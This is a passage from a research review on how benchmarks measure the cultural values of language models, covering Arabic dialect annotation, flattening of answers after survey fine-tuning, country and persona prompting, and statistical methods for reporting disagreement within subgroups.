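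Their results are less clear than that. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of sarcastic sentences that annotators found with the share of their "sarcastic" labels that were correct. A perfect score is 1. The last row is calculated from the number of sarcastic sentences in each dialect.

| Annotators | Egyptian and Sudanese texts | Levantine texts | Gulf texts | Maghrebi texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
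| Egyptian and Sudanese speakers | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Levantine speakers | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Gulf speaker (one person) | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Maghrebi speakers | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Someone who calls every sentence sarcastic | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

Across the rows, Maghrebi speakers do best on Maghrebi texts, but so do Levantine speakers, none of whom claimed to know that dialect. The Maghrebi texts are easier to score well on because 39% of them are sarcastic, compared with 6% of the Gulf texts. Comparing down the columns is fairer because everyone in a column labels texts in the same dialect. Native speakers come first in only one column, where they tie with Levantine speakers.

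There were too few annotators and too few Maghrebi sentences (only 54) to show that native speakers have no advantage. There is some evidence that understanding the dialect matters, since annotators generally did better on sentences whose dialect they identified correctly. Levantine speakers scored 0.70 on the Egyptian and Sudanese texts they had identified correctly and 0.46 on the ones they had not. But clearer sentences may be easier both to annotate and to match to a dialect.

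A more definite risk is that annotators will misidentify dialects. In the study, Egyptian and Sudanese speakers, who were half of the annotators, labeled more than half of the Levantine, Gulf, Maghrebi and MSA texts as Egyptian or Sudanese. If a benchmark's makers let such a pool decide which texts are Egyptian, the Egyptian part will contain many texts from elsewhere.

### Misunderstanding that looks like disagreement

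Suppose a benchmark asks Egyptians and Moroccans whether a reply written in Egyptian Arabic is acceptable. The share of a group that approves is

observed approval = (1 − u) × v + u × g

where u is the share who misunderstand the reply, v is the approval rate among those who understand it, and g is the approval rate among those who don't. Suppose that 90% of both groups would approve if they understood. All the Egyptians do, so their result is 90%. If 30% of the Moroccans misunderstand and half of those approve, the Moroccan result is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%. The benchmark would report a 12-point difference in values between two groups that have the same values.

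Misunderstanding can also hide a real difference. If only 60% of Moroccans would approve of the reply once they understood it, but those who misunderstand it approve by default, the measured approval rate among Moroccans is 72%. A true gap of 30 points then appears to be 18 points.

Recruiting more annotators doesn't help, because the new ones misunderstand just as often. Keleg and colleagues recommend sending strongly dialectal texts to native speakers and letting any Arabic speaker label the rest. This reduces errors, but if only Egyptians label Egyptian texts and only Moroccans label Moroccan ones, the two groups never judge the same material, so differences in their labels could come from either the people or the texts. To compare values, it would be better to give both groups the same content in a version that each understands. ArabCulture-Dialogue's matched MSA and dialect versions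 would make this possible. If Moroccans and Egyptians disagree about a dialogue in Egyptian Arabic but agree about it in MSA, the dialect probably caused the disagreement.

Written explanations also help to distinguish misunderstanding from disagreement. AraBehave's raters came from Egypt, Sudan, Syria, Qatar and Algeria, and had to justify every score in writing. Their justifications averaged 46 words. On the most contested items, some raters gave an answer 1 out of 5 and others gave the same answer 5, all with coherent reasons. That is good evidence of a real difference in values, or at least in views of what is appropriate. The benchmark nevertheless uses the mean of three ratings as the answer's score, so when raters split this way the score can end up near 3, which on its scale means "neutral or context-dependent".

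MSA versions also have a drawback, because judges who are comfortable with MSA are more educated than the population as a whole. Bergman and Diab point out that MSA is fully accessible only to people with a certain level of schooling, and that about 80% of adults in the Arab world, and 75% of women, have basic literacy. The 110 people who contributed ideas for AraBehave's prompts all had university degrees.

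### Does a dialect prompt change a model's values?

People who share a dialect can hold different values. Devout and secular Cairenes speak alike, as do a father and daughter who disagree about her career. Conversely, the large majority against recognizing Israel in the Arab Opinion Index spans countries with very different dialects. *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its ethics statement, treating dialect labels as annotations for linguistic analysis and "not as fixed social or national identities".

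A model might still treat dialect as a clue to who is asking, and adjust its answers. There is little evidence on whether this happens with questions about values. None of the benchmarks in the first table tests a model on the same value question in several dialects and compares its answers with those of each dialect's speakers.

The available evidence is indirect. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* found that asking AraBehave's questions in English instead of Arabic lowered cultural appropriateness scores for all but one model, so the choice of language can matter. MENAValues found that models' answers for different Arab countries clustered together when the prompts were in Arabic. But neither result distinguishes between Arabic dialects.

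ArabCulture-Dialogue compares MSA with dialect, and GPT-5's choices were about equally accurate in both. Gemma's accuracy on Moroccan customs fell by 24 points in dialect, probably because it failed to understand the dialect. A model that had used the dialect as a clue to the speaker's country should have done better. Al Kautsar and colleagues cite a 2024 study of English by Hofmann and others, which found that models' prejudice against a dialect predicts their decisions about its speakers' character, employability and criminality. That finding concerns how a model judges the speaker rather than which values it expresses.

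Researchers could test directly, and fairly cheaply, whether a model uses dialect as a clue to nationality. Native speakers would translate a few hundred survey questions into dialects such as those of Casablanca, Cairo and Riyadh, without naming a country. Researchers would then put each version to the model many times, along with several rewordings in MSA to show how much answers vary with wording alone. If the Casablanca version moved the answers closer to Moroccans' and the Cairo version moved them closer to Egyptians', the model would be using dialect as a clue to nationality. If every dialect moved the answers in the same direction, the cause would more likely be informality or poor comprehension.

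Even the first result would not be clearly desirable. If southern Egyptians are more conservative, a model that infers conservative views from a southern accent would be closer to the regional average, but it would be wrong about every southerner who isn't conservative.

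## What happens to models steered toward one pooled target?

Developers can steer a model toward a target group by training it on the group's survey answers or by naming the group in the prompt. If they score its answers one at a time, each question has a best answer, which is the mean for the pooled-mean score, the median for individual agreement, and the most common choice for a majority rule. The model scores highest by giving that answer for every member of the group, except where a persona's details help predict a different answer.

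*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) had 16 models predict 10,000 answers that people in 12 non-Arab countries gave to six World Values Survey questions. Each prompt described the respondent in about 60 words. The most accurate model got 57.9% right. Always choosing the most common answer in the respondent's country would have got 63.2% right, but it would have portrayed everyone in a country as giving the same answer to each question.

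Ziaei also trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model directly on a pooled score. The reward for an answer increased with the number of people in the same country who had chosen it, much like the scoring rule in the Korean benchmark KorNAT. The model's accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47.5%, but the standard deviation of its answers within a country fell from 73% of the human figure to 21%, because always giving the most common answer maximizes the reward.

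### Fine-tuning on survey answers

In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) six open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They used World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries, including Jordan, Morocco and Tunisia. The training data contained individuals' answers rather than national averages, so it included minority views. The models then answered 31 questions as 80 other people from each country, using prompts that gave each person's region, sex, age, class, education and marital status.

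The paper's two main measures, alignment and diversity, both use the common scoring formula, multiplied by 100. Alignment is the average closeness of the model's answers to those of the matching respondents, a form of individual agreement. Diversity is the average distance between the model's answers for two people from different countries. If the model answers 1 for a Jordanian and 2 for a Russian on a four-point question, the pair scores 33, and identical answers score 0.

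Fine-tuning raised alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but diversity fell below 11 for every model, compared with 37.9 for the survey respondents. The table also shows the majority-choice rate (the share of answers that match the most common human answer) and the average number of different options each model used per question.

| | Diversity before and after | Majority-choice rate before and after | Options used before and after |
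|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 17.5 → 5.7 | 40.9% → 47.6% | 2.48 → 1.07 |
| Llama 3 | 21.6 → 10.0 | 40.8% → 57.7% | 2.06 → 1.51 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24.5 → 3.9 | 41.6% → 56.5% | 2.31 → 1.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 31.2 → 5.1 | 40.6% → 55.6% | 2.66 → 1.06 |
| Qwen 3 | 21.3 → 10.0 | 38.5% → 52.3% | 2.39 → 1.42 |
| Mistral | 26.9 → 5.7 | 40.2% → 54.8% | 2.64 → 1.19 |
| Survey respondents | 37.9 | 50.0% | 3.61 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models anchor their answers to the majority, which the figures only partly support. Gemma 2 gave nearly everyone the same answer to each question, but more than half the time that answer wasn't the most common human one.

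Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of people chose "trust somewhat" and 27% chose "do not trust very much". After fine-tuning, nearly all the models gave only the second answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was a cautious choice close to most human answers, but always answering "trust somewhat" would have been closer, with an individual agreement of 0.79 compared with 0.74.

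The paper also overstates how uniform the models' answers became. It says that with a diversity score this low, people from different countries would get identical answers over 90% of the time. That would be true if every difference counted as 100. If differing answers to a four-point question are always one step apart, a score of 10 means that 30% of the pairs differ.

Fine-tuning on data from all 14 countries had a mixed effect on minorities. Alignment with the Nigerian group that the models represented worst fell for three models and rose for the other three. When the researchers left out the American and Australian data, alignment with this group fell for all six models.

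Steering a model toward a country can make its replies recognizably more typical of that country. *PLURAL* trained a separate version of a Llama model for each of five countries, which reduced the model's distance from the countries' average GLOBE scores by up to 27.7%. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained models' replies to be more typical of their country's values. But the first test used national averages, and the second asked evaluators about typical values rather than their own, so a model that gave every Indian the same typical reply could do well on both.

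### Variation inside a country

Zhang and colleagues' diversity score mixes differences between countries with disagreement inside them. Suppose there are only two countries. If everyone in one answers 1 on a four-point question and everyone in the other answers 4, the score is 100, although neither country disagrees internally. If both are evenly split between 1 and 4, the score is 50, although their averages are identical.

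The diversity score limits how much answers can vary within countries. If two Jordanians' answers are both close to a Russian's, they can't be far from each other. The average distance between compatriots is therefore at most twice the score. For the fine-tuned Llama 3.1, this limit is about 8, which leaves little room for disagreement within any country. For Llama 3 it is 20, which is much less informative.

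Ziaei measured the spread within each country directly. Without any survey training, GPT-5.4-mini kept 65% of the human standard deviation and Claude Opus 4 kept 60%. The most accurate model, a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model that Ziaei fine-tuned on the survey, kept 50% on average. It kept 70% to 87% in the five Western countries, but only 11% in Nigeria. Yao and colleagues found a similar narrowing in simulated respondents from East and Southeast Asia.

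When a model makes one best guess per person, its answers inevitably vary less than people's answers do, because people who fit the same description often disagree. Ziaei estimates that the best possible guesses would keep about 31% of the human spread. The Tulu model kept less than the corresponding estimates for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so in those countries it missed differences that the descriptions could have predicted.

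These percentages rest on only six questions, and one of them asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. The Tulu model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents, while Kenyans averaged 3.4 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always"). Few developers would want an assistant to endorse any answer other than "never", but a simulation of Kenyan opinion that leaves those answers out is inaccurate.

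### Why the answers become uniform

Zhang and colleagues propose a "low-rank" explanation, in which fine-tuning can change a model's internal representations only along a few independent directions, too few to keep many cultures apart. As evidence, they recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for each question. In most tests, fewer than 10% of the neurons in this set before fine-tuning were still in it afterwards, and the new set was smaller.

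They acknowledge that this doesn't establish a cause. A model that gives everyone nearly the same answer may need fewer neurons, so the narrower activity could be a result of the uniform answers.

A simpler explanation is that the researchers tested the models at temperature 0, which makes a model always give its most probable answer. Suppose a model has learned that 39% of people choose one option and fewer choose any other, and it assigns the same probabilities for every persona. It will then choose that option for everyone, so its diversity score is zero even though its probabilities match the human distribution exactly.

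Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, avoided this problem by reading the probabilities. They fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on three surveys, including the World Values Survey. They then compared the models with real people from the same demographic group on how often two answers to the same question would match.

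Before training, for three of the four models, two answers from the same model were typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely to match as two people's answers. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, all four models typically had match rates within 10% of the human rate. The share of answers going to each option also became much more accurate. With smaller training sets, the model that started closest to the human rate initially became too uniform.

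Skobelev and colleagues used a training method called LoRA, which restricts each change to a few independent directions, and the models still learned to vary their answers. This is good evidence against the low-rank explanation, at least as a general rule. A lack of data is also unlikely to explain the flattening that Zhang and colleagues found, because they used 24,324 training examples, although these included three wordings of each question. Reading the probabilities of their fine-tuned models would show how much of the flattening comes from the temperature setting.

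Temperature can't explain every case. When Ziaei raised it to 1.0, so that two fine-tuned models chose answers according to their own probabilities, only 3.7% and 7.1% of their answers changed, respectively. The probabilities had become concentrated on one answer.

The training objective probably explains the difference. Skobelev and colleagues trained their models to predict people's answers, which a model does best by learning what share of people chose each option. Ziaei's two models learned from pairs of answers to prefer one person's answer over another's, which doesn't require learning the correct shares. The data matter too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 models on 15 tasks and found that the same training method reduced diversity by different amounts depending on the data.

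### Naming the country in a prompt

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can tell it which country they have in mind. In July 2026, Wedgwood and colleagues tested this with 101 World Values Survey questions and 13 language-country pairs, including Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. They compared four prompts, each in the local language. The first asked only the question, the second added that the user was from the country, the third asked the model to answer as if it were from there, and the fourth asked how someone from there would answer.

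The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model's answers to the human ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline is the model's answer in English with no country named, and negative numbers mean the answers moved further away.

| | Language only | User's country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
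| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, although Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of those prompts. The improvements were small compared with how much the answers changed. With the prediction prompt, GPT-5.4's answers changed by an average of 0.26 but came only 0.07 closer to people's.

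This design can't show whether a model moved toward a country's distribution, because the researchers scored only one answer for each model, prompt, country and question. For an ordered question, the Wasserstein distance between a single answer and a distribution is the average distance from that answer to each person's answer, which is 1 minus individual agreement. This distance is smallest for the median answer, or for the most common answer if the options have no order. The study therefore shows movement toward the center of a country's answers, which usually lies near the mean, but not whether the model reproduces their spread.

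Researchers can measure the spread without drawing repeated answers by asking a model to estimate the share of people choosing each option, as *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) does.

For the three Arab countries, the average improvement with the prediction prompt was 0.121 for Gemini, 0.114 for GPT-5.4, 0.088 for Qwen and 0.036 for Claude. The improvement was much smaller for Britain, Canada and the United States. One reason is that the models' default answers in English were further from Arab opinion, which left more room to improve. The largest gains were on religion, while questions about trust in institutions remained difficult.

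A general belief that Arabs are religious would improve the answers for all three countries, so the gains don't show that the models can tell Jordanians from Moroccans. The clustering of Arab countries in MENAValues gives reason to doubt that they can. Specialization didn't help the Arabic model Jais either, as its answers moved slightly away from people's when it was asked for a prediction.

### Saudi and American personas

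*Calibrated to Whom?* examines how nationality, age, gender and language affect the answers of JEV, a model TypeSafe released in September 2026. JEV returns a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. The target groups are Saudis and Americans, but the reference point is the difference between the two countries' scores on Hofstede's six dimensions.

Asseri and Asseri wrote 12 Saudi personas and 12 matching American ones. Each specified a country, and most also specified a gender, an age group or both. They prompted JEV to answer the 24 questions of Hofstede's 2013 questionnaire as each persona and with no persona, in both English and Arabic. They repeated every prompt 30 times in each of eight formats, which produced 288,000 answers.

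In the main format, changing the persona from American to Saudi moved JEV's scores 87% of the way along Hofstede's difference in English and 62% in Arabic. But the scores also moved in other directions, so the remaining distance was 62% of Hofstede's difference in English and 60% in Arabic. Similarly, someone who walks 87 meters north and 61 meters east toward a point 100 meters due north is still 62 meters away from it.

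The largest error was on long-term orientation, where the Saudi personas scored 33 points below the American ones in English, while Hofstede's Saudi score is 10 points above the American one. Replacing Hofstede's Saudi scores with those from Almutairi and colleagues' student survey raises the share covered in English to 104% and the remaining distance to 69%. So whether JEV exaggerates the national difference depends on which Saudi scores are right, and neither set is reliable enough to settle that.

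Asseri and Asseri also combined persona descriptions in one language with questions in the other. Arabic questions lowered the share covered by about 30 points, and Arabic descriptions by only about 4. Because they used only one translation of the questionnaire, it's impossible to tell whether Arabic itself or the wording of that translation caused the drop.

Prompting JEV in Arabic without a persona didn't move its answers toward those of the average Saudi persona. On a scale where 0 is the average American persona and 1 is the average Saudi persona, its answers were at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic. This is a reason for caution about benchmarks that use the language of a prompt to represent a country, as one version of the Cultural Alignment Test does.

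The personas also varied within each country. Older Saudi personas scored 58 points lower on individualism than young ones, while the gap between Saudi and American personas was 74 points in English and 54 in Arabic. On masculinity, the age gap was 88 points, larger than any gap between the two nationalities. Asseri and Asseri don't compare these age gaps with differences among real Saudis, and they regard the gaps as stereotyped. A model can therefore give varied answers for a country's people without representing their actual disagreements.

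JEV gives a probability for every option, but the researchers averaged these into one expected answer per question. They say the natural next step is a comparison with real Saudi answer distributions.

### What carries over to newer models

Central answers have an advantage under the scoring rules, whichever model gives them. How a prompt mentions a country will probably still matter too, since it mattered for models from several companies, though the best wording may change. *Calibrated to Whom?* found the same general direction of national difference in all eight formats, but JEV is an unusual kind of model, so its exact percentages may not apply to others.

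It is less clear that newer models will give answers that are too uniform. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that 43% of respondents had a great deal of confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that answer for only 5% of them and the middle category for 86%. On the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions were too spread out, with 1.64 times the variance of the real answers. A correction that helps one model could make another worse, so developers need to measure the spread of each model's answers.

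No one has tested whether the largest recent models show the flattening that Zhang and colleagues observed. Their models had at most 9 billion parameters and went through the training data only once. A larger model, or a small one with more training, might learn finer differences between people. Ziaei's 70-billion-parameter model also lost variation, so size alone doesn't prevent the loss, but that model had a different training objective.

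None of these studies reports how much disagreement a steered model preserves within an Arab country. Zhang and colleagues included three Arab countries but measured diversity only between countries, and Wedgwood and colleagues collected too few answers per question to measure spread. Researchers could measure it by sampling a model's answers repeatedly for each country in MENAValues and comparing them with the survey's response distributions.

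## How can a benchmark report variation inside a group?

A benchmark must report more than one number per group to show how well a model represents people who disagree. The reporting options are easier to compare using an invented region of three equally weighted countries, where people answer one question on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
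| Country A | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 2 | 1 |
| Country B | 10% | 10% | 60% | 10% | 10% | 3 | 1 |
| Country C | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 4 | 1 |
| Region | 17% | 17% | 33% | 17% | 17% | 3 | 1.67 |

A model that always answers 3 gets a pooled-mean score of 1.0 for this region. An author who has the survey's individual answers can add all the figures below without new interviews if the survey included enough people in each country.

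### The full response distribution

For questions with ordered options, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) divides the Wasserstein distance by the scale's range, subtracts the result from 1 and averages over all questions. The region's answers are an average distance of one step from 3, so a model that always answers 3 scores 0.75 instead of 1.0.

The human side of the comparison takes little work. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which tests models against Asian public opinion, adds up respondents' answers using survey weights. The model's side takes more, because it requires either answer probabilities or many repeated answers. But the comparison exposes errors like one reported in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*. On a ten-point item related to religion, 37% of middle-aged American men chose 10, while the model put 90% of its probability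 on 5.

The choice of distance measure can change how closely a model appears to match a group. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models' estimates with a survey of security experts. The estimates looked close to the survey by Jensen-Shannon divergence, but most models did badly on a score based on chi-square, which divides each squared gap by the expected share. Suppose 37% of people choose the first of two options and a model gives it 63%. The similarity is 0.95 by Jensen-Shannon divergence and about 0.78 by the chi-square score, 1 ÷ (1 + χ²).

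A distribution score for the whole region doesn't show which subgroup a model misses. If half of a model's answers follow country A's distribution and half follow B's, the model leaves out C and scores 0.875. A model that mixes B and C in the same way leaves out A and gets the same score. Worse, a model could give C's answers when asked about A, and A's when asked about C. Its combined answers would match the region perfectly and score 1.0, although it would score 0.5 for each of those two countries.

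### Scores by subgroup

Scoring each country separately solves this problem. Under the common formula, the model that always answers 3 gets 0.75 for country A, 1.0 for B and 0.75 for C.

Each score needs a confidence interval, usually computed with the bootstrap. Researchers draw respondents at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original. They recompute the score for a thousand or more such samples and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For country A's score of 0.75, the interval is about ±0.015 with 1,000 respondents and about ±0.15 with ten. Country B's true score is 1.0, so sampling error can only lower the measured score, and with ten respondents the expected score is 0.94.

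An uncertainty interval covers only the sources of random variation that the author resampled. Wightman and colleagues report intervals within ±0.005 for their overall scores, but those scores use each model's most common answer to a question, so the intervals leave out variation among a model's answers. About a quarter of DeepSeek V4's answers differed from its most common answer to the same question. An author should resample both the people and the model's answers.

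Existing surveys often allow only rough comparisons between subgroups. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divided the 2,012 Singaporeans in the World Values Survey into 98 overlapping subgroups by sex, age, ethnicity, religion and pairs of these traits. It used a subgroup's answer to a question only if at least 30 members had responded. GPT-4.1 predicted the subgroups' most common answers correctly 57.4% of the time, and models were generally better at emulating young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. A subgroup of 30 still has a margin of error of up to ±18 percentage points, so some of the survey answers used to score the models may be wrong.

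A dataset designed to compare subgroups costs more. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) introduced DIVE, a set of safety ratings for 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. They recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, and paid them $22.50 each, which came to more than $14,000 for the 637 raters who passed the quality checks. Each rater saw only about 50 images, so a typical image has about one rating from each combination. DIVE can show how young Black women rate violent images in general, but not how they rate a particular image.

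### The worst subgroup and the spread

A long list of subgroup scores is hard to read, so some papers summarize it. *APPA* (2026), which introduces a method for training models on several groups' preferences, reports the average group score next to the lowest one. In the example, these are 0.83 and 0.75. *APPA* averages over questions before finding the lowest group score, so a group that the model represents badly only on religion may not stand out. Reporting the lowest group score for each topic would reveal this gap.

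Tan and colleagues use two measures of spread. The normalized range is the difference between the best and worst scores, divided by the best. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, so it takes every subgroup into account. In the example, the two measures are 0.25 and 0.14. When the researchers fine-tuned small models on subgroups' answers, accuracy on new combinations of traits improved by 17.4% on average, but this average does not show that the gaps between subgroups widened when measured by distance from the right answer.

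A small spread between subgroup scores isn't necessarily good, because a model can serve everyone equally badly. The lowest score also tends to be too low when there are many subgroups. If 100 subgroups all have a true score of 0.80 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, the lowest estimate will typically be near 0.75 by chance.

### How much disagreement lies between subgroups

The variance between the three countries' means is 0.67 and the total variance is 1.67, so 40% of the disagreement lies between countries. An author can repeat the calculation for religion, age or education to see which division accounts for the most disagreement. The calculation requires only individual answers, but it describes only the people, not any model.

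Chance produces some variance between subgroups even when they are identical. For k subgroups of equal size with N respondents in total, the expected share of variance between subgroups is (k − 1) ÷ (N − 1). Three identical countries with ten respondents each would show about 7% on average, so a reported share of 7% in a sample of that size would not be evidence that the countries differ.

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) estimated how much of the variation in safety ratings between raters is explained by their cultural zone on the Inglehart-Welzel map. Out of 1,062 candidate records, they found only eight datasets that recorded both where raters came from and their demographic traits. In six of the eight, knowing a rater's zone improved predictions of their ratings, even after accounting for the available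 demographic traits. But on average the zone explained only 5% of the variance between raters, about as much as demographic traits did.

That 5% probably understates the role of culture, because it concerns how strict raters are overall. If one zone is stricter about religion and another about sex, the differences can cancel out. Computing the share for each topic would avoid this.

An author can also compare the differences a model predicts between subgroups with the real ones. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used ratings of 150 everyday scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Four models estimated each society's average rating of each scenario. For each scenario, the researchers divided the standard deviation of a model's 90 estimates by that of the 90 survey averages.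 The average ratio was between 0.43 and 0.49, so the estimates varied less than half as much as the survey averages. The models also often misjudged how societies differed, with a correlation of only 0.23 to 0.33 between estimated and real averages across societies.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, so differences in question wording don't affect the comparison between them. None of the four models recovered the difference between the two countries, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. A score for a pooled Arab group couldn't have revealed that failure.

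### Multilevel models and small subgroups

The mean of a small subgroup may be far from the truth, but discarding it erases the subgroup. A multilevel model offers a compromise by pulling each subgroup's mean toward the overall mean, and pulling small subgroups more. In the simplest version,

estimate = w × subgroup mean + (1 − w) × overall mean

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ² ÷ n)

where τ² is the variance between the subgroups' true means, σ² is the variance within each subgroup and n is the number of respondents in the subgroup. In the example, τ² is 0.67 and σ² is 1. With ten respondents, w is 0.67 ÷ (0.67 + 0.1) = 0.87. If ten people from country A happen to average 1.5, the estimate is 0.87 × 1.5 + 0.13 × 3 = 1.70, which is closer to the true mean of 2. With 100 respondents, w is 0.99 and the adjustment hardly matters.

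The weight also depends on how much subgroups differ. If τ² were only 0.05, w would be 0.33 for ten respondents, because an unusual result would more likely be due to chance. In practice, the author has to estimate τ², which requires data from more than three countries. Saakyan and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that such estimates become imprecise with fewer than six groups.

Shrinkage, which pulls each subgroup's estimated mean toward the mean of the whole group, reduces the average error but is also a mild form of pooling. A small minority whose values really are unusual will look more ordinary than it is. Authors should therefore publish the unadjusted means too, where privacy allows. Pulling a subgroup's mean toward those of similar subgroups instead does less damage.

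*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to predict a subgroup's full distribution from a small sample. In two examples from the European Social Survey, its predictions came closer to the full data than those of other fine-tuning methods. But a benchmark that used this method would be scoring language models against a language model's predictions.

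### The DICES safety ratings

Multilevel models also help analyze disagreement among annotators. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. It has about 70 raters for each of 990 conversations and 123 for each of another 350, while most annotation projects use three to five per item. In the smaller set, every rater judged every conversation, so differences between groups can't come from their having seen different material. The dataset keeps each rater's answers and demographic traits instead of only a final verdict.

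The researchers removed 19 careless raters from the smaller set, which left 104. The majority's verdict differed from a safety expert's on 34% of the conversations, usually because the expert considered a reply unsafe and most raters didn't.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analyzed both sets. In one conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Of the 104 raters, 59% called this unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because the 34-point gap has a margin of error of about ±27 points and the researchers chose the conversation as an illustration.

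Their main analysis combined ratings of all 1,340 conversations by 252 people. It modeled each rating using the conversation's severity and the rater's general strictness, demographic traits, and combinations of those traits. Ethnicity alone had no clear effect for most groups, but some combinations of traits did. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation "unsafe", while South Asian women were less likely than White raters to rate one "safe". Separate tables for ethnicity and gender would not have shown these differences.

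A multilevel model doesn't automatically shrink the estimate for every subgroup. Homan and colleagues' model shrank estimates for individual raters and conversations, but it included ethnicity as an ordinary predictor with a weak prior assumption. It therefore did little to limit the effect of chance on the estimate for the smallest category, "Other". To protect anonymity, the researchers had merged seven people into this category: four Middle Eastern or North African raters, two who didn't report their ethnicity and one who identified as "other". The model estimated that people in this category were 2.6 times as likely as White raters to withhold a "safe" rating, but that number can't be taken as a finding about Middle Eastern people.

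Later studies suggest that demographic effects in DICES are modest. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that raters' traits were weak predictors of their safety ratings. Saakyan and colleagues found that demographic traits explained 7.4% of the variance between raters in the larger set. These results are compatible with Homan and colleagues' findings, because a real difference between groups can still be small compared with the differences among their members.

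### A human baseline

A model's score is easier to interpret next to the score that people from the same group would get. The author splits the respondents at random into two halves and scores one half's mean against the other's, as if it had come from a model. Averaging over many splits gives the baseline. In country A, halves of ten people score about 0.91 and halves of 500 score about 0.99. A model that scores 0.91 against one half has done as well as anyone could expect if the halves have ten people, but has clear room for improvement if they have 500.

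Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) used such a baseline in Baltimore in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*. They had GPT-4.1 answer 22 new survey questions as simulated residents, and registered its predictions before 1,161 real residents answered. They then ranked the questions in several ways and split the residents 1,000 times. In the table, 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

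| Questions ranked by | One half of residents and the other | GPT-4.1 and one half |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Variance of answers | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Difference between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.35 | 0.03 |

The 0.51 result is nearly as good as the data allow, while the 0.71 result is well below its limit. Without the baseline, 0.71 would look better. The model was poor at predicting which questions divide people, although the residents' own ranking was very stable. Its failure on politics is harder to interpret, because conservatives and liberals differed so little on these mostly local questions that even the two halves of residents barely agreed.

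The human baseline is easy to compute, but the samples need to be the same size. GPT-4.1 scored 0.57 on employment when compared with all residents, which seems to beat the human score of 0.55, but it scored 0.51, below the human score, when compared with half of them. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated survey respondents, reports a human ceiling of about 0.83 based on 53 people, while its model samples have 100. Smaller samples are noisier, so that ceiling is probably too low. The audit also scores 100 real respondents against all 263 people in the survey. This matches the model's sample size but raises the human score somewhat, because the 100 are among the 263.

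Individual agreement needs a different baseline, the highest score any single answer could get. In country A, that score is 0.80, from always answering 2. The model that always answers 3 scores 0.70, so it could gain only 0.10 of the missing 0.30 without knowing more about each person. Two people picked at random from country A agree at 0.73 on average.

### Flagging contested items

An author can also mark the questions on which subgroups disagree. Tan and colleagues do this with a Modal Diversity Score, which is the entropy of the subgroups' most common answers divided by its highest possible value. The score is 0 if every subgroup has the same most common answer, and 1 if the subgroups are spread as evenly as possible over different ones. In the invented region, the most common answers are 1, 3 and 5, so the score is 1.

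In Singapore, all subgroups had the same most common answer to 49 of the 214 questions. Religious values were the most contested topic. When asked how much they worried about a war, women aged 35 and over most often answered "very much", while men of every age and younger women most often answered "not much".

This score reflects only the most common answer, so Tan and colleagues also compared the subgroups' full distributions of answers. Religious values were still the most divisive.

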